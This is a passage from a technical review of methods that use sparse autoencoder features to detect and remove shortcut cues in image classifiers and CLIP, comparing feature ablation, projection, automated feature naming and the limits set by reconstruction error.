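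The sharp initial rise on Waterbirds is some evidence that ablation was responsible there. The ISIC result is harder to interpret because, with ResNet50, the score stays between 74.6% and 74.9% whether the auditor has 25 or 200 labels per group. Ahsan and colleagues take this as a sign that specific features clearly encode the bandage, but the score would also stay flat if the gain came from the reconstruction and the choice of features hardly mattered.

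Choosing settings also requires labels. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, retested several correction methods on small datasets with very strong shortcuts. Tuning became unreliable because the validation data contained so few images that broke the correlation. Ahsan and colleagues had a balanced validation set with 200 images per group, which an auditor of a real medical dataset would often lack.

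### Ablating features inside CLIP

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) also used shortcut labels to choose features, but in a model not trained for the task. CLIP learned from captioned images to give matching images and texts similar embeddings. To use it as a classifier, one writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and picks the caption whose embedding is most similar to the image's. Any shortcut must therefore come from the captioned images CLIP learned from.

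The researchers zeroed, in one layer at a time, every feature whose average strength was at least a threshold τ higher with the shortcut than without it. They chose τ on validation data in two ways. In the strict version, they looked for the best overall and worst-group accuracy together, while in the relaxed version they allowed other groups to lose up to 4% accuracy.

One dataset was CelebA, a collection of annotated celebrity photographs. The task was to predict gender, with blond hair as the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 77.8% for the baseline, 81.1% for the best strict result and 86.7% for the best relaxed result. On Waterbirds, the corresponding figures were 22.4%, 24.6% and 36.6%.

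The strict gains are small. The CelebA percentages are consistent with CLIP correctly classifying 140 of the 180 images in the worst group before and 146 after. For Waterbirds, they are consistent with 144 of 642 before and 158 after. These are also the best results across 12 layers and several SAEs, and picking the highest of many test scores favours those that are high by chance.

Joseph and colleagues included a control that Ahsan and colleagues lacked. Ablating random SAE features left the worst group's score within about a point of the baseline, so the larger relaxed gains depend on the choice of features. Ablating individual neurons reached at most 80.6% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, it left both scores unchanged from the baseline in every layer, perhaps because the search found no useful neurons to ablate.

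### With only the shortcut's name

CLIP can compare images with text, so an auditor can describe a shortcut instead of labelling images for it. *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) introduces a method called DIAL that uses this ability. The auditor supplies descriptions of the shortcut's forms, such as "land background" and "water background", along with an SAE trained on CLIP's image embeddings.

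For each description a, CLIP first sorts the images into a set P that seems to match it and a set N that doesn't. Every feature then gets a score, in which t_a is the embedding of the description:

S(j, a) = (mean of f_j over P − mean of f_j over N) × cos(v_j, t_a)

The first factor is four times the covariance in Ahsan and colleagues' correlation when P and N are the same size, but with CLIP's guesses in place of the human labels. The second factor, the cosine similarity between the feature's direction and the description, matters little. On Waterbirds with the larger of two CLIP models, the first factor alone gave 68.9% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 68.7% for both factors and 50.3% for the cosine alone.

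DIAL sorts the features by the size of S and keeps as many as it takes to account for a fraction α of the total. This fraction was 0.1 for ISIC but 0.65 or 0.75 for Waterbirds, where the shortcut is a whole background and many features may share it. DIAL then discards the features whose directions agree least with the average of the set. (It also gives the remaining directions different weights, but stretching a direction doesn't change the subspace that the set spans, so only the discarding affects the result.)

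Let the columns of Q be perpendicular directions of length one that span this subspace, and let x̂ be the reconstruction. DIAL removes a share λ of whatever part of x̂ lies in the subspace:

x_clean = x̂ − λ Q Qᵀ x̂

It does this only for images that look suspicious. Let ŷ be CLIP's own prediction for an image and t_c the text embedding of class c. Each class gets a centre:

μ_c = (1 − w) × (mean embedding of images with ŷ = c) + w × t_c

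An image is suspect if its nearest class centre is not that of ŷ, or if most of its nearest neighbours have a different prediction. The reasoning is that a shortcut tends to place an image far from the centre of its true class.

The settings also come from a search that uses no labels. For DIAL, settings score higher in this search when they leave the suspect images about equally similar to the two opposing descriptions, here land and water.

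### Zeroing a feature or projecting out its direction

Ahsan and colleagues set feature strengths to zero, whereas DIAL projects out directions. The difference follows from the SAE's equation. Let K be the set of selected features. Zeroing them removes Σ f_j v_j over K. A full projection, with λ = 1, removes:

Q Qᵀ x̂ = Σ f_j v_j over K + Q Qᵀ (b + Σ f_j v_j over all other features)

Projection therefore removes everything that zeroing does, plus any part of the offset and of the unselected features that lies in the same subspace.

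Suppose a two-dimensional activation is the sum of two active features, with no offset. The selected feature, for water, has direction (1, 0) and strength 3. The unselected one has direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 2, so the activation is (4.2, 1.6). Zeroing the water feature leaves (1.2, 1.6), which still has a component of 1.2 along the water direction. Projecting out that direction leaves (0, 1.6). If the unselected feature responds to ripples, projection helps by removing part of the shortcut that the selection missed. If it responds to webbed feet, projection removes some of the evidence that the classifier should use.

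Yalavarthi and colleagues found projection much more effective than zeroing, and suggest that this is because it also removes shortcut features that the selection missed. They acknowledge the risk to nearby legitimate features, and another of their results shows that the risk is real. With the larger CLIP model on Waterbirds, projecting every image instead of only the suspect ones lowered worst-group accuracy from 69.2% to 51.6%. Unlike zeroing, projection can affect an image even when the selected features are off.

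Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the two operations on CelebA with the roles of the attributes reversed. They wanted CLIP to recognise hair colour without being influenced by gender. They zeroed the selected features by subtracting them from the original embedding, which keeps the residual, so poor reconstruction can't explain their results.

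The KL divergence measures remaining bias and is zero when the images that CLIP retrieves have the same gender mix as the dataset. The area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC) in the worst group measures usefulness. ROC-AUC is the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The features in the table are those whose strengths differed most between images of men and women.

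| Removal | Gender skew (KL) | Worst-group ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Zeroing | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Projection, decoder directions | 0.067 | 0.652 |
| Projection, encoder directions | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Projection, one axis of encoder differences | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Projecting out the decoder directions, as DIAL does, removed no more bias here than zeroing the features. Projecting out the encoder directions, which determine when a feature fires, removed more. The results also depended on which features were chosen. When the researchers chose them with a linear probe, zeroing increased the skew to 0.260, while decoder projection reduced it to 0.083.

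Zeroing and full projection both made the model much worse at recognising hair colour. Bărbălau and colleagues think the selected features represent combinations such as "human and male" or "human and female" rather than gender alone, so removing them also removes information about hair. To fix this, they combine the encoder directions into a single axis, with positive weights for one gender and negative weights for the other, so that the shared "human" part cancels out. Projecting out this axis restores the ROC-AUC to 0.752 but removes only about 30% of the skew, compared with 69% for the full encoder projection.

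Projection can do similar damage without an SAE. *SEM* (Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) removed gender from CLIP's embeddings of captions such as "a photo of a female doctor". Their average similarity to the original caption without a gender was 0.415 after ordinary projection and 0.878 after adjusting the strengths of SAE features instead. Adjusting the features also made the male and female captions more alike. An SAE can therefore make removal more precise, as long as its features don't mix the shortcut with the task.

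### With neither labels nor a name

DIAL+, from the same paper as DIAL, replaces the auditor's description with a test of each feature's effect. For image i, it removes one feature at a time from the reconstruction and checks whether the predicted class changes. With x̂_i,¬j for the reconstruction without feature j, the influential features are:

I_i = { j : prediction from x̂_i,¬j ≠ prediction from x̂_i }

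DIAL+ then counts how often each feature is influential among the suspect images, which it finds in the same way as DIAL:

ν_j = number of suspect images i for which j is in I_i

The features with the highest counts become the set K, and the projection proceeds as before.

A feature can change a prediction without being a shortcut. In the toy activation used to explain SAEs, water contributed 2.4 and webbed feet 0.6 to a reconstructed "waterbird" score of 4.2. If the "landbird" score is 3, removing water changes the prediction but removing webbed feet doesn't. If the "landbird" score is 4, removing either one changes it. DIAL+ relies on the restriction to suspect images to distinguish shortcuts from other features that change predictions, assuming that shortcuts are usually what pushes those images towards the wrong class. It can also miss a shortcut that several features share, since the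 remaining features may be enough to keep the prediction the same when one is removed.

The table gives average and worst-group accuracy, in percent. ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 are the smaller and larger CLIP models. The medical rows use BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images. The CelebA task is to predict hair colour, with gender as the shortcut. The COVID-19 dataset consists of chest X-rays.

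| Dataset and model | Uncorrected: average / worst | DIAL (named): average / worst | DIAL+ (unnamed): average / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 83.7 / 31.9 | 82.6 / 68.7 | 82.3 / 69.2 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 68.5 / 41.4 | 71.9 / 52.8 | 68.5 / 42.3 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 81.2 / 73.4 | 86.9 / 85.2 | 86.5 / 85.2 |
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 84.3 / 78.9 | 85.5 / 83.5 | 85.3 / 83.4 |
| ISIC | 70.2 / 42.2 | 70.7 / 68.4 | 68.9 / 65.5 |
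| COVID-19 | 61.8 / 44.8 | 61.1 / 48.3 | 61.1 / 48.3 |

In four of the six rows, DIAL+ substantially improves worst-group accuracy and comes within three points of the version that is given the shortcut's name. On ISIC it gains 23 points. The COVID-19 improvement is too small to mean much, since the worst-group scores are consistent with 13 and 14 correct answers out of 29, a difference that may come from a single X-ray.

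On Waterbirds, results can be unpredictable when the shortcut isn't named. With ViT-L/14, DIAL+ raises worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 69.2%, slightly more than DIAL does. With ViT-B/32, DIAL+ barely improves it, although naming the background raises it to 52.8%.

Yalavarthi and colleagues suggest that land and water backgrounds are too varied for a short description to capture. That might explain DIAL's modest result on ViT-B/32, but DIAL+ doesn't use a description. Errors in the starting predictions may be part of the problem. ViT-B/32 misclassifies nearly a third of the images, about twice as many as ViT-L/14, and both the class centres and the list of suspect images depend on those predictions. (The two models also learned from different image collections, so size isn't the only difference between them.)

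The better results on ViT-B/32 didn't require an SAE. Ideal Words, which changes only the captions and also needs no labels, reached 60.3% accuracy on the worst group. On ViT-L/14, its worst-group accuracy was 64.2%, lower than that of DIAL and DIAL+, but its average accuracy was higher, at 87.7%.

The outcome also depends on the type of SAE. Yalavarthi and colleagues used a Matryoshka SAE for their main results. With DIAL on ViT-L/14, replacing it with a JumpReLU SAE lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.7% to 56.0%, and replacing it with a TopK variant lowered it to 41.5%. On COVID-19, the same replacements gave 34.5% and 20.7%, both worse than no correction. The paper does not report results for reconstruction without projection, which would be especially useful here because DIAL edits the reconstruction.

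### Letting a language model judge the features

DIAL+ does not check whether a feature is a legitimate basis for the decision. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used a language model to judge this. Their classifier detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. The two were perfectly correlated in the training set, where 576 patients had both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 had neither.

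The researchers trained an SAE with 12,288 features on an existing X-ray model and kept the 120 features that best separated the two classes. Claude Opus 5.5 then described each feature and scored it from 0 to 10. With one prompt, it rated whether the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. With a more general prompt, it rated whether the feature marked a spurious cue rather than evidence of pneumothorax, and 38 features scored at least 8.

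Fel and colleagues used these features to sort a separate set of images instead of ablating them. Within each diagnosis, they compared the 40% of images where the features were strongest with the 40% where they were weakest, and derived up to eight directions from the differences. They then trained the classifier's final layer, penalizing it for depending on these directions. For a single direction v and a classifier score s(x), one version of the penalty is the average of ⟨∇s(x), v⟩², which is zero when moving the activation slightly along v doesn't change the score.

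Accuracy on the worst group was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on data balanced for drains. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the balanced result with features from either prompt. Each group had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. Small differences above 56% are therefore weak evidence, but the gain over ordinary training is more convincing.

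The experiment still used knowledge of the drain that an auditor who suspected nothing would not have had. Fel and colleagues chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images labelled for drains, and they sorted images from a set they had balanced for drains. Even the general prompt directed the language model towards medical equipment.

Guimard and colleagues avoid the judgement differently, by specifying what the model should rely on. One version of their method takes a caption and several paraphrases, finds the SAE features that fire unusually strongly on them, and weakens the rest. For searches such as "a photo of a criminal" on one face dataset, it reduced the racial skew of the results from 0.237 to 0.170 in KL divergence, while a version that was given the names of the racial groups reduced it only to 0.231. The first version works without a theory of what is wrong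 with the model, so it can't show an auditor which of the weakened features had been causing the skew.

### How much of the evidence concerns unnamed shortcuts

In all of these image classification experiments, the researchers had to know the shortcut in advance, because measuring worst-group accuracy requires a label for the shortcut on each test image. Ahsan et al. and Joseph et al. also used such labels to select features, and DIAL used a description of the shortcut, so their results are about removing shortcuts, not discovering them.

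DIAL+ and the general prompt of Fel and colleagues rediscovered known shortcuts with little or no direct information about them, which is evidence that a dictionary can reveal a shortcut the auditor didn't name. But worst-group accuracy measures only the effect of the shortcut that defines the groups, so it might not have changed if DIAL+ had also removed an unknown one.

The best candidates for previously unnamed shortcuts are some of the other features that Claude flagged in the X-ray study. These features respond to heart monitor leads, text printed on the image, and the image's borders. Fel and colleagues suggest that such cues may help explain why several directions worked better than one, but variation in the drains themselves would explain it equally well. They did not test the other cues separately, so whether the classifier used them is unknown.

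The failure on ViT-B/32 may be the most relevant result for an auditor who does not already suspect a particular shortcut. DIAL+ ran normally, selecting features and editing the embeddings, and average accuracy stayed at 68.48%. Only the background labels showed that the shortcut was still there.

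## Deciding whether a feature is a shortcut the classifier uses

Suppose an auditor of a skin-lesion classifier finds a feature that fires on images with coloured patches. Before calling it a shortcut, the auditor has to establish three claims:

1. The feature stands for coloured patches, not for something that merely goes with them.
2. The classifier's output depends on the feature.
3. A coloured patch is not a legitimate basis for the diagnosis.

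The inputs on which a feature fires are evidence for its name, but a feature with an accurate name may have no effect on the output. Showing that the output depends on the feature requires an intervention. Even a feature with a large effect may not be a shortcut, because it could represent a real symptom. People have to decide whether the dependence is legitimate, based on what the classifier is for.

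### Naming a feature

The usual way to name a feature is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. People did this by hand for the 67 features in SHIFT, but a whole dictionary is too large for that. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used the language model Llama 3.1 70B instead. For each feature, they showed it forty 32-token passages with the active tokens marked and asked for a short description. They put the cost at $200 per million features.

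A feature's description depends on which passages it is based on. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the strongest examples are concise but often don't fit the weaker activations. Sampling evenly across all activation strengths can produce descriptions too broad to be useful.

A second model then scores the description. In a detection test, it uses the description to predict which new passages activate the feature. In a fuzzing test, it predicts whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. A description that scores well on fuzzing but worse on detection probably identifies the right words but not the right context.

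These scores depend heavily on the inactive examples. For example, if a feature fires only on lesions with a patch and a model describes it as "skin lesion", the description would look perfect when tested against random photographs but would do no better than chance against lesions without patches. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds harder inactive examples, on which a different feature with a similar direction fires. It also has two language models test each other's descriptions.

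Shortcuts make it even harder to tell what a feature represents. In the archive that Nauta and colleagues used, no malignant image had a patch, so no natural image could be used to distinguish a feature for "patch" from one for "benign lesion with a patch". An auditor would have to create malignant images with patches, as Nauta and colleagues did.

A feature can also have an accurate name but fail to fire on many texts that fit it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write ten new texts resembling each feature's activating examples, and measured how often the feature fired on them. In a dictionary of one million features, they examined 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

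The new texts don't seem to be the problem. Human raters, who didn't know which texts were which, judged that 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the feature were indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves. A "patch" feature with this defect would fail to activate on many images with patches, and ablating it would not affect the classifier's use of those patches.

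In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) generate feature descriptions without choosing examples. They insert a feature's direction into a language model's activations and train the model's later layers to describe it. The description is still a hypothesis about when the feature fires, so it needs the same tests as a description based on examples.

### High scores from nearly random directions

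Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether a high interpretability score shows that training has found meaningful directions. They trained ordinary SAEs on the activations of Gemma-2-2B, along with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random start must stay at or above 0.8.
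- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine what each feature responds to stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The paper tested 200 features sampled from each SAE. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from up to 15 of its strongest examples, and a separate instance of the model used the description to classify 100 texts, 50 that activated the feature and 50 random ones that did not. In the main result, which comes from a single training run, accuracy was 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

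The high score seems to come from the soft-frozen decoder, for which the paper also gives 0.88. Its directions are only partly random, because training can still change them. A direction with cosine 0.8 to its random start r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where training can choose any unit vector u perpendicular to r. The direction can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any direction in the space, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

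The encoder of this baseline is also fully trained. The interpretability test depends only on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, so a good score is less surprising than it first appears. In the harsher test, with the encoder frozen, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

Given this result, we can't infer that the model itself uses a feature's direction just because the feature is easy to describe. The description can still be accurate. If a feature with a half-random direction fires reliably on coloured patches, "coloured patch" correctly describes when it fires. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

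They also tested causal editing, which is closer to what an auditor does with a shortcut. The test copies the strengths of selected features from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still giving its language as French. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.73 and the trained one 0.72. Scores fell to about 0.55 with a strictly frozen decoder and 0.64 with a strictly frozen encoder. Because the procedure learns which features to copy, many imprecise features can together produce a clean edit, so a successful edit is weak evidence that any one of them corresponds to a single property.

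Most of the shortcut experiments use images, for which there is less evidence from random baselines. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random SAEs on four layers of CLIP by looking at example images. Some trained features were clearer in two of the layers, but many in the other two were ambiguous.

### Suppressing a feature and blurring what it marks

Even a well-tested name for a feature doesn't show whether the classifier uses the feature. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes a language model produce words about reputation, although no simple description fits the inputs that activate it. An auditor who named features only from their inputs would probably misjudge what this one does.

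An auditor can test whether a classifier depends on a feature by changing either the feature or the input. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, did both on the same images, using a classifier that distinguishes 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. The classifier's last stage divides each image into a 7 × 7 grid, and Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the activations at the grid positions. He chose eight features with recognisable themes, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, and tested each on the 50 patches where it fired most strongly.

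The table gives the average drop in the true-class logit, the classifier's raw score for the correct family. The controls suppress a random feature or blur a random region of the same image.

| Intervention | Logit drop | Control | Predictions changed | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress feature at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Suppress feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |
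| Blur the marked patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Blur the 3 × 3 region around it | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% | 4.5% |

If a rival family's score stays the same, a drop of 0.098 in the correct family's score lowers its odds against that rival by about 9%, and a drop of 4.503 lowers them by about 99%. Sharma measured the effect of suppression against the SAE's reconstruction with no feature suppressed, so poor reconstruction can't explain why the effect is small.

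Sharma's explanation is that the evidence for an aircraft family is spread over many features and positions. A simplified model shows how this produces the gap. Let the class score be a weighted sum of feature strengths, with weights w_j, and let f_j′ be the strengths after blurring. Then:

drop from suppressing feature i = w_i f_i

drop from blurring = Σ w_j (f_j − f_j′), summed over all features

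If ten features respond to the landing gear and its surroundings, and each adds 0.5 to the score, suppressing one lowers the score by 0.5, while blurring that whole area lowers it by 5. The classifier also averages the activations over the 49 positions, so removing a feature at one position changes only one forty-ninth of that average.

The gap was widest for a feature that mostly marks flap track fairings, the pods under an airliner's wings. Suppressing the feature everywhere lowered the logit by 0.012, while blurring the 3 × 3 regions around it lowered the logit by 5.846 and changed 54% of the predictions.

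Suppressing one feature can therefore badly understate how much the classifier relies on a property, as with the overlapping gender cues in the biographies. Blurring can overstate it. A 3 × 3 region covers up to 18% of the image, and blurring it also removes parts of the aircraft unrelated to the feature, so the test shows that the region matters but not which property in it matters. A more specific edit, such as the pasted patches that Nauta and colleagues compared with artificial skin, is better evidence.

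Eight hand-picked features from one SAE can't establish how large the gap usually is. The test images were also easy for the classifier, since suppressing a feature changed the probability of the correct family by less than 0.001 on average. Predictions would presumably have changed more often on borderline images.

### Observe, hypothesise and intervene

*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) combines naming and intervention in one procedure. The researcher starts with a prediction, such as CLIP labelling a photograph "blue jay", then selects part of the image, here the wing, and looks up the features that fire most strongly there. The example images for those features suggest a hypothesis, in this case that the model relies on blue feathers. To test this, the researcher lowers the blue-feather feature and checks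 whether the prediction changes as the hypothesis implies. In this example, it changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. The intervention keeps the residual, as in the hair-colour experiment by Bărbălau and colleagues, so any change in the output comes from the edited features.

In a second example, Stevens and colleagues labeled the regions of a scene using DINOv2, an image model trained without captions. When they suppressed a "sand" feature across the whole image, the labels of the sandy areas changed to "earth, ground" and "water", while the labels elsewhere hardly changed. This checks whether the feature is named correctly as well as whether the labels depend on it, because suppressing a feature that also represented something else would probably have changed the labels of other regions.

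The procedure tests a prediction that could fail, whereas looking at example images does not. But the published evidence consists of examples selected through manual exploration, with no count of how often the predicted change failed to occur. This selection may partly explain why one feature was enough to change the bird label while none of Sharma's eight changed an aircraft label. The two birds also differ mainly in colour, so a single feature could plausibly represent most of the difference. The size of the edit matters too, because a large enough edit along almost any direction can change a prediction.

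### Unexpected dependencies in CLIP

In these experiments, a person chose which features to test. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) instead searched CLIP automatically for unexpected dependencies, and their work is the closest so far to real discovery with SAE features. They trained SAEs with 30,000 features on the embedding that CLIP compares with a caption. They then used attribution patching to estimate each feature's relevance R_j, which is how much the similarity score would fall without that feature.

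Switching off the most relevant features first lowered scores faster than choosing features by activation strength alone. In some models, the most active feature contributed nothing to the output.

The search compares a feature's relevance on images of a class with its relevance on other images that CLIP wrongly scores highly for that class. From about 200 images per ImageNet class, Dreyer and colleagues calculated the mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j of the relevance. They flagged a feature if, on a high-scoring image from outside the class:

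z = (R_j − μ_j) / σ_j > 3

A person then reviewed the flagged features. The resulting collection has 232 failure cases:

- 76 involve words with several meanings, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine.
- 78 involve compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat".
- 21 involve writing that appears in the image.
- 57 involve spurious correlations.

Only some of these are shortcuts in the usual sense. A caption that says "crane" is ambiguous, so CLIP is not wrong to match it to a machine. When the problem was an ambiguous word, fuller descriptions and caption templates together helped CLIP separate true class images from misleading ones, raising the ROC-AUC by 0.151. They made no measurable difference to the spurious correlations, which supports distinguishing the two problems.

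The number of new discoveries is also uncertain. The test set includes 50 spurious correlations that Neuhaus and colleagues had already found with neural PCA. If the 57 include those 50, which the paper leaves unclear, only seven are new.

The z-score has a blind spot for common shortcuts. Suppose a feature has relevance 1 on a share p of the class images and 0 on the rest. Its mean is p and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so an outside image with relevance 1 gets:

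z = √((1 − p) / p)

The score exceeds 3 only if p, the share of the class's images that contain the feature, is below 10%. A coloured patch in half of the benign lesion images would score 1, and a water background in 95% of the waterbird images would score about 0.2. The rule is therefore suited to finding associations that are rare within the class, but the most harmful shortcuts are often common there.

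Dreyer and colleagues found their most convincing example by inspecting the most relevant features directly. They trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma from the embeddings of a CLIP model adapted to skin lesions. Two of the most influential features for "not melanoma" responded to red or pink backgrounds. To test whether the classifier relied on these colors, they increased the red in the test images. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%, as expected if the classifier treated red as evidence against melanoma.

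They then retrained the classifier on embeddings randomly shifted along the red direction, and the same edit lowered melanoma accuracy by 5.1 points instead of 20.6. An SAE feature suggested that the classifier depended on redness, without anyone having to list redness as a candidate first. Editing the images confirmed this without relying on the SAE.

The edit is weaker evidence for the feature's name. It doubled the red values across the whole image, up to the maximum, which reddened the lesion as well as the skin around it. The result shows that the classifier responds to red, but not that it responds to red in the background. A similar change to green or blue would have shown how much of the loss came from the images looking unusual.

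### Whether the dependence is legitimate

The location of the red affects whether using it is a mistake, because the colour can be a symptom in one part of the photograph but incidental in the background. After retraining, one of the two features counted as evidence for melanoma, which Dreyer and colleagues consider valid if the red is on the lesion itself.

Measuring the classifier cannot settle whether a feature it uses is a shortcut. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither property causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that this definition makes the correlation between tides and moonlight spurious, because the moon's phase drives both, even though moonlight could be useful for predicting tides. A correlation can also hold outside the dataset and still be considered spurious. Waterbirds do tend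 to appear near water, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* counts the background as spurious when the task is to identify the bird.

Bell and Wang read 65 machine learning papers on spurious correlations and found that very few used a causal definition. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, it failed on new data, a person wouldn't use it, or using it would cause harm.

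These standards can conflict, as they do for the chest drain in the X-ray experiment by Fel and colleagues. A drain is not part of a collapsed lung, so it is a shortcut by the standard of relevance. But drains probably accompany collapsed lungs in most hospitals, so a classifier that uses them might generalise well, and a radiologist would notice the drain too. The strongest objection to using drains is the potential harm, because the classifier could miss collapsed lungs in patients who have no drain and may not have been treated yet.

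A language model can apply one of these standards to thousands of features, but someone has to choose the standard and write it into the prompt. Given the same classifier, features and ablation results, a hospital that wants to find untreated patients has to reject the drain, while an archivist sorting old X-rays by diagnosis might be glad to use it.

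## The part of the activation that no feature describes

An auditor could name and test every feature in a dictionary and still not account for the classifier's output, because the output also depends on the residual, the part of the activation left over after the features are added up.

When the classifier's last step is a weighted sum, the gap has an exact expression. Let the score be s(x) = w · x + c, where w is the vector of weights and the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. Replacing x with the SAE's decomposition, and writing r(x) for the residual, gives:

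s(x) = (c + w · b) + Σ f_i(x) (w · v_i) + w · r(x)

The part in brackets is the same for every input. Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution, which is the feature's strength times the effect of its direction on the score. The last term is the contribution from the part of the activation that no feature describes. In the toy activation used to explain SAEs, this term was 0.02 out of a score of 4.22, but SAE training doesn't guarantee that it will be that small.

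### How 98% explained variance can miss most of the output

Explained variance depends on the size of the residual in every direction, but the residual affects the score only through its component along w. Suppose the activations vary independently along perpendicular directions, with a total variance of 100. Suppose also that the dictionary perfectly reproduces every direction except one, which represents a shortcut.

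| Direction | Variance | Weight | Variance in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, missing from the dictionary | 2 | 5 | 5² × 2 = 50 |
| Intended property | 8 | 2 | 2² × 8 = 32 |
| Everything else | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 82 |

The dictionary explains 98% of the variance in the activations, but the direction it misses accounts for 61% of the variance in the classifier's score (50 of 82 units). An auditor who looked only at the features would conclude that the classifier relies on the intended property alone.

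Explained variance limits the last term only loosely. The variance of w · r is at most ‖w‖² times the total variance of the residual, or 29 × 2 = 58 in this example. This dictionary would have to explain 99.86% of the activation's variance for that bound to guarantee that the residual contributes no more than 5% of the score's variance. The SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M explained between 85% and 99%.

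The variances in the table add up to the score's variance only because the directions vary independently. A shortcut and the intended property are usually correlated in the training data, so a better measure of the residual's share is Cov(w · r, s) / Var(s). Shares defined this way sum to one across all the terms. If the two properties in the example had a correlation of 0.9, the score's variance would be 154 and the residual's share 56%, so the conclusion would hardly change.

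We should also expect large weights on directions with little variance. If two classes vary equally around their averages and the directions vary independently, the standard formula for a linear classifier makes each direction's weight proportional to the difference between the class averages divided by the variance within a class. A direction that hardly varies except between the classes therefore gets a large weight, even though leaving it out adds little to the squared error that SAE training minimises.

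The last term is easy to drop without noticing. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and approximates the probe's output as the sum of feature contributions alone. To show that the SAE represents the activations faithfully, the paper reports a cosine similarity of 0.89 between activation and reconstruction and a normalised squared error of 0.21. Both figures average over all directions, so neither shows how much of the probe's output the sum misses.

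Ablating 16 features that contribute strongly to the probe's output changed the model's true-or-false answer on 17.6% of statements, about as many as removing the probe's entire direction (18.1%). This suggests the dictionary contains much of what affects the answer along that direction. But ablating a feature also removes parts of the activation that the probe ignores, so the two percentages don't measure the residual's share.

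### Whether variance and effect come apart in real models

The worked example shows only what can happen. Shi and colleagues describe two measurements in language models that support the same conclusion. In the first, researchers split the vector for a concept into a small part, built from 16 directions chosen for their influence on the model's words, and a remainder. The small part contained a median of 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. The experiment didn't test whether an SAE would miss the small part.

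The second measurement shows that an SAE can waste features. At one point in a model, the direction with the most variance affected the output only at the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 features for this direction, whereas an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two.

Explained variance is also a poor guide to behaviour in comparisons between SAEs. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs that explain less variance than standard ones but preserve more of a language model's performance when their reconstructions replace the activations at several layers at once. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at the same point in Gemma-3 1B, using three behaviours and 1,800 prompt-level measurements for each. The share of unexplained variance was almost uncorrelated with errors in predicting the direction of joint feature effects (correlations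 between −0.11 and −0.01).

The residual can also be harmless. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), it is nearly perpendicular (cosine about 0.01) to the direction that most affects the model's prediction, and the model predicts better from the reconstruction than from the original activation. But this depended on a special training objective as well as a particular way of choosing layers. Ordinary TopK SAEs at the same layers did not produce the improvement.

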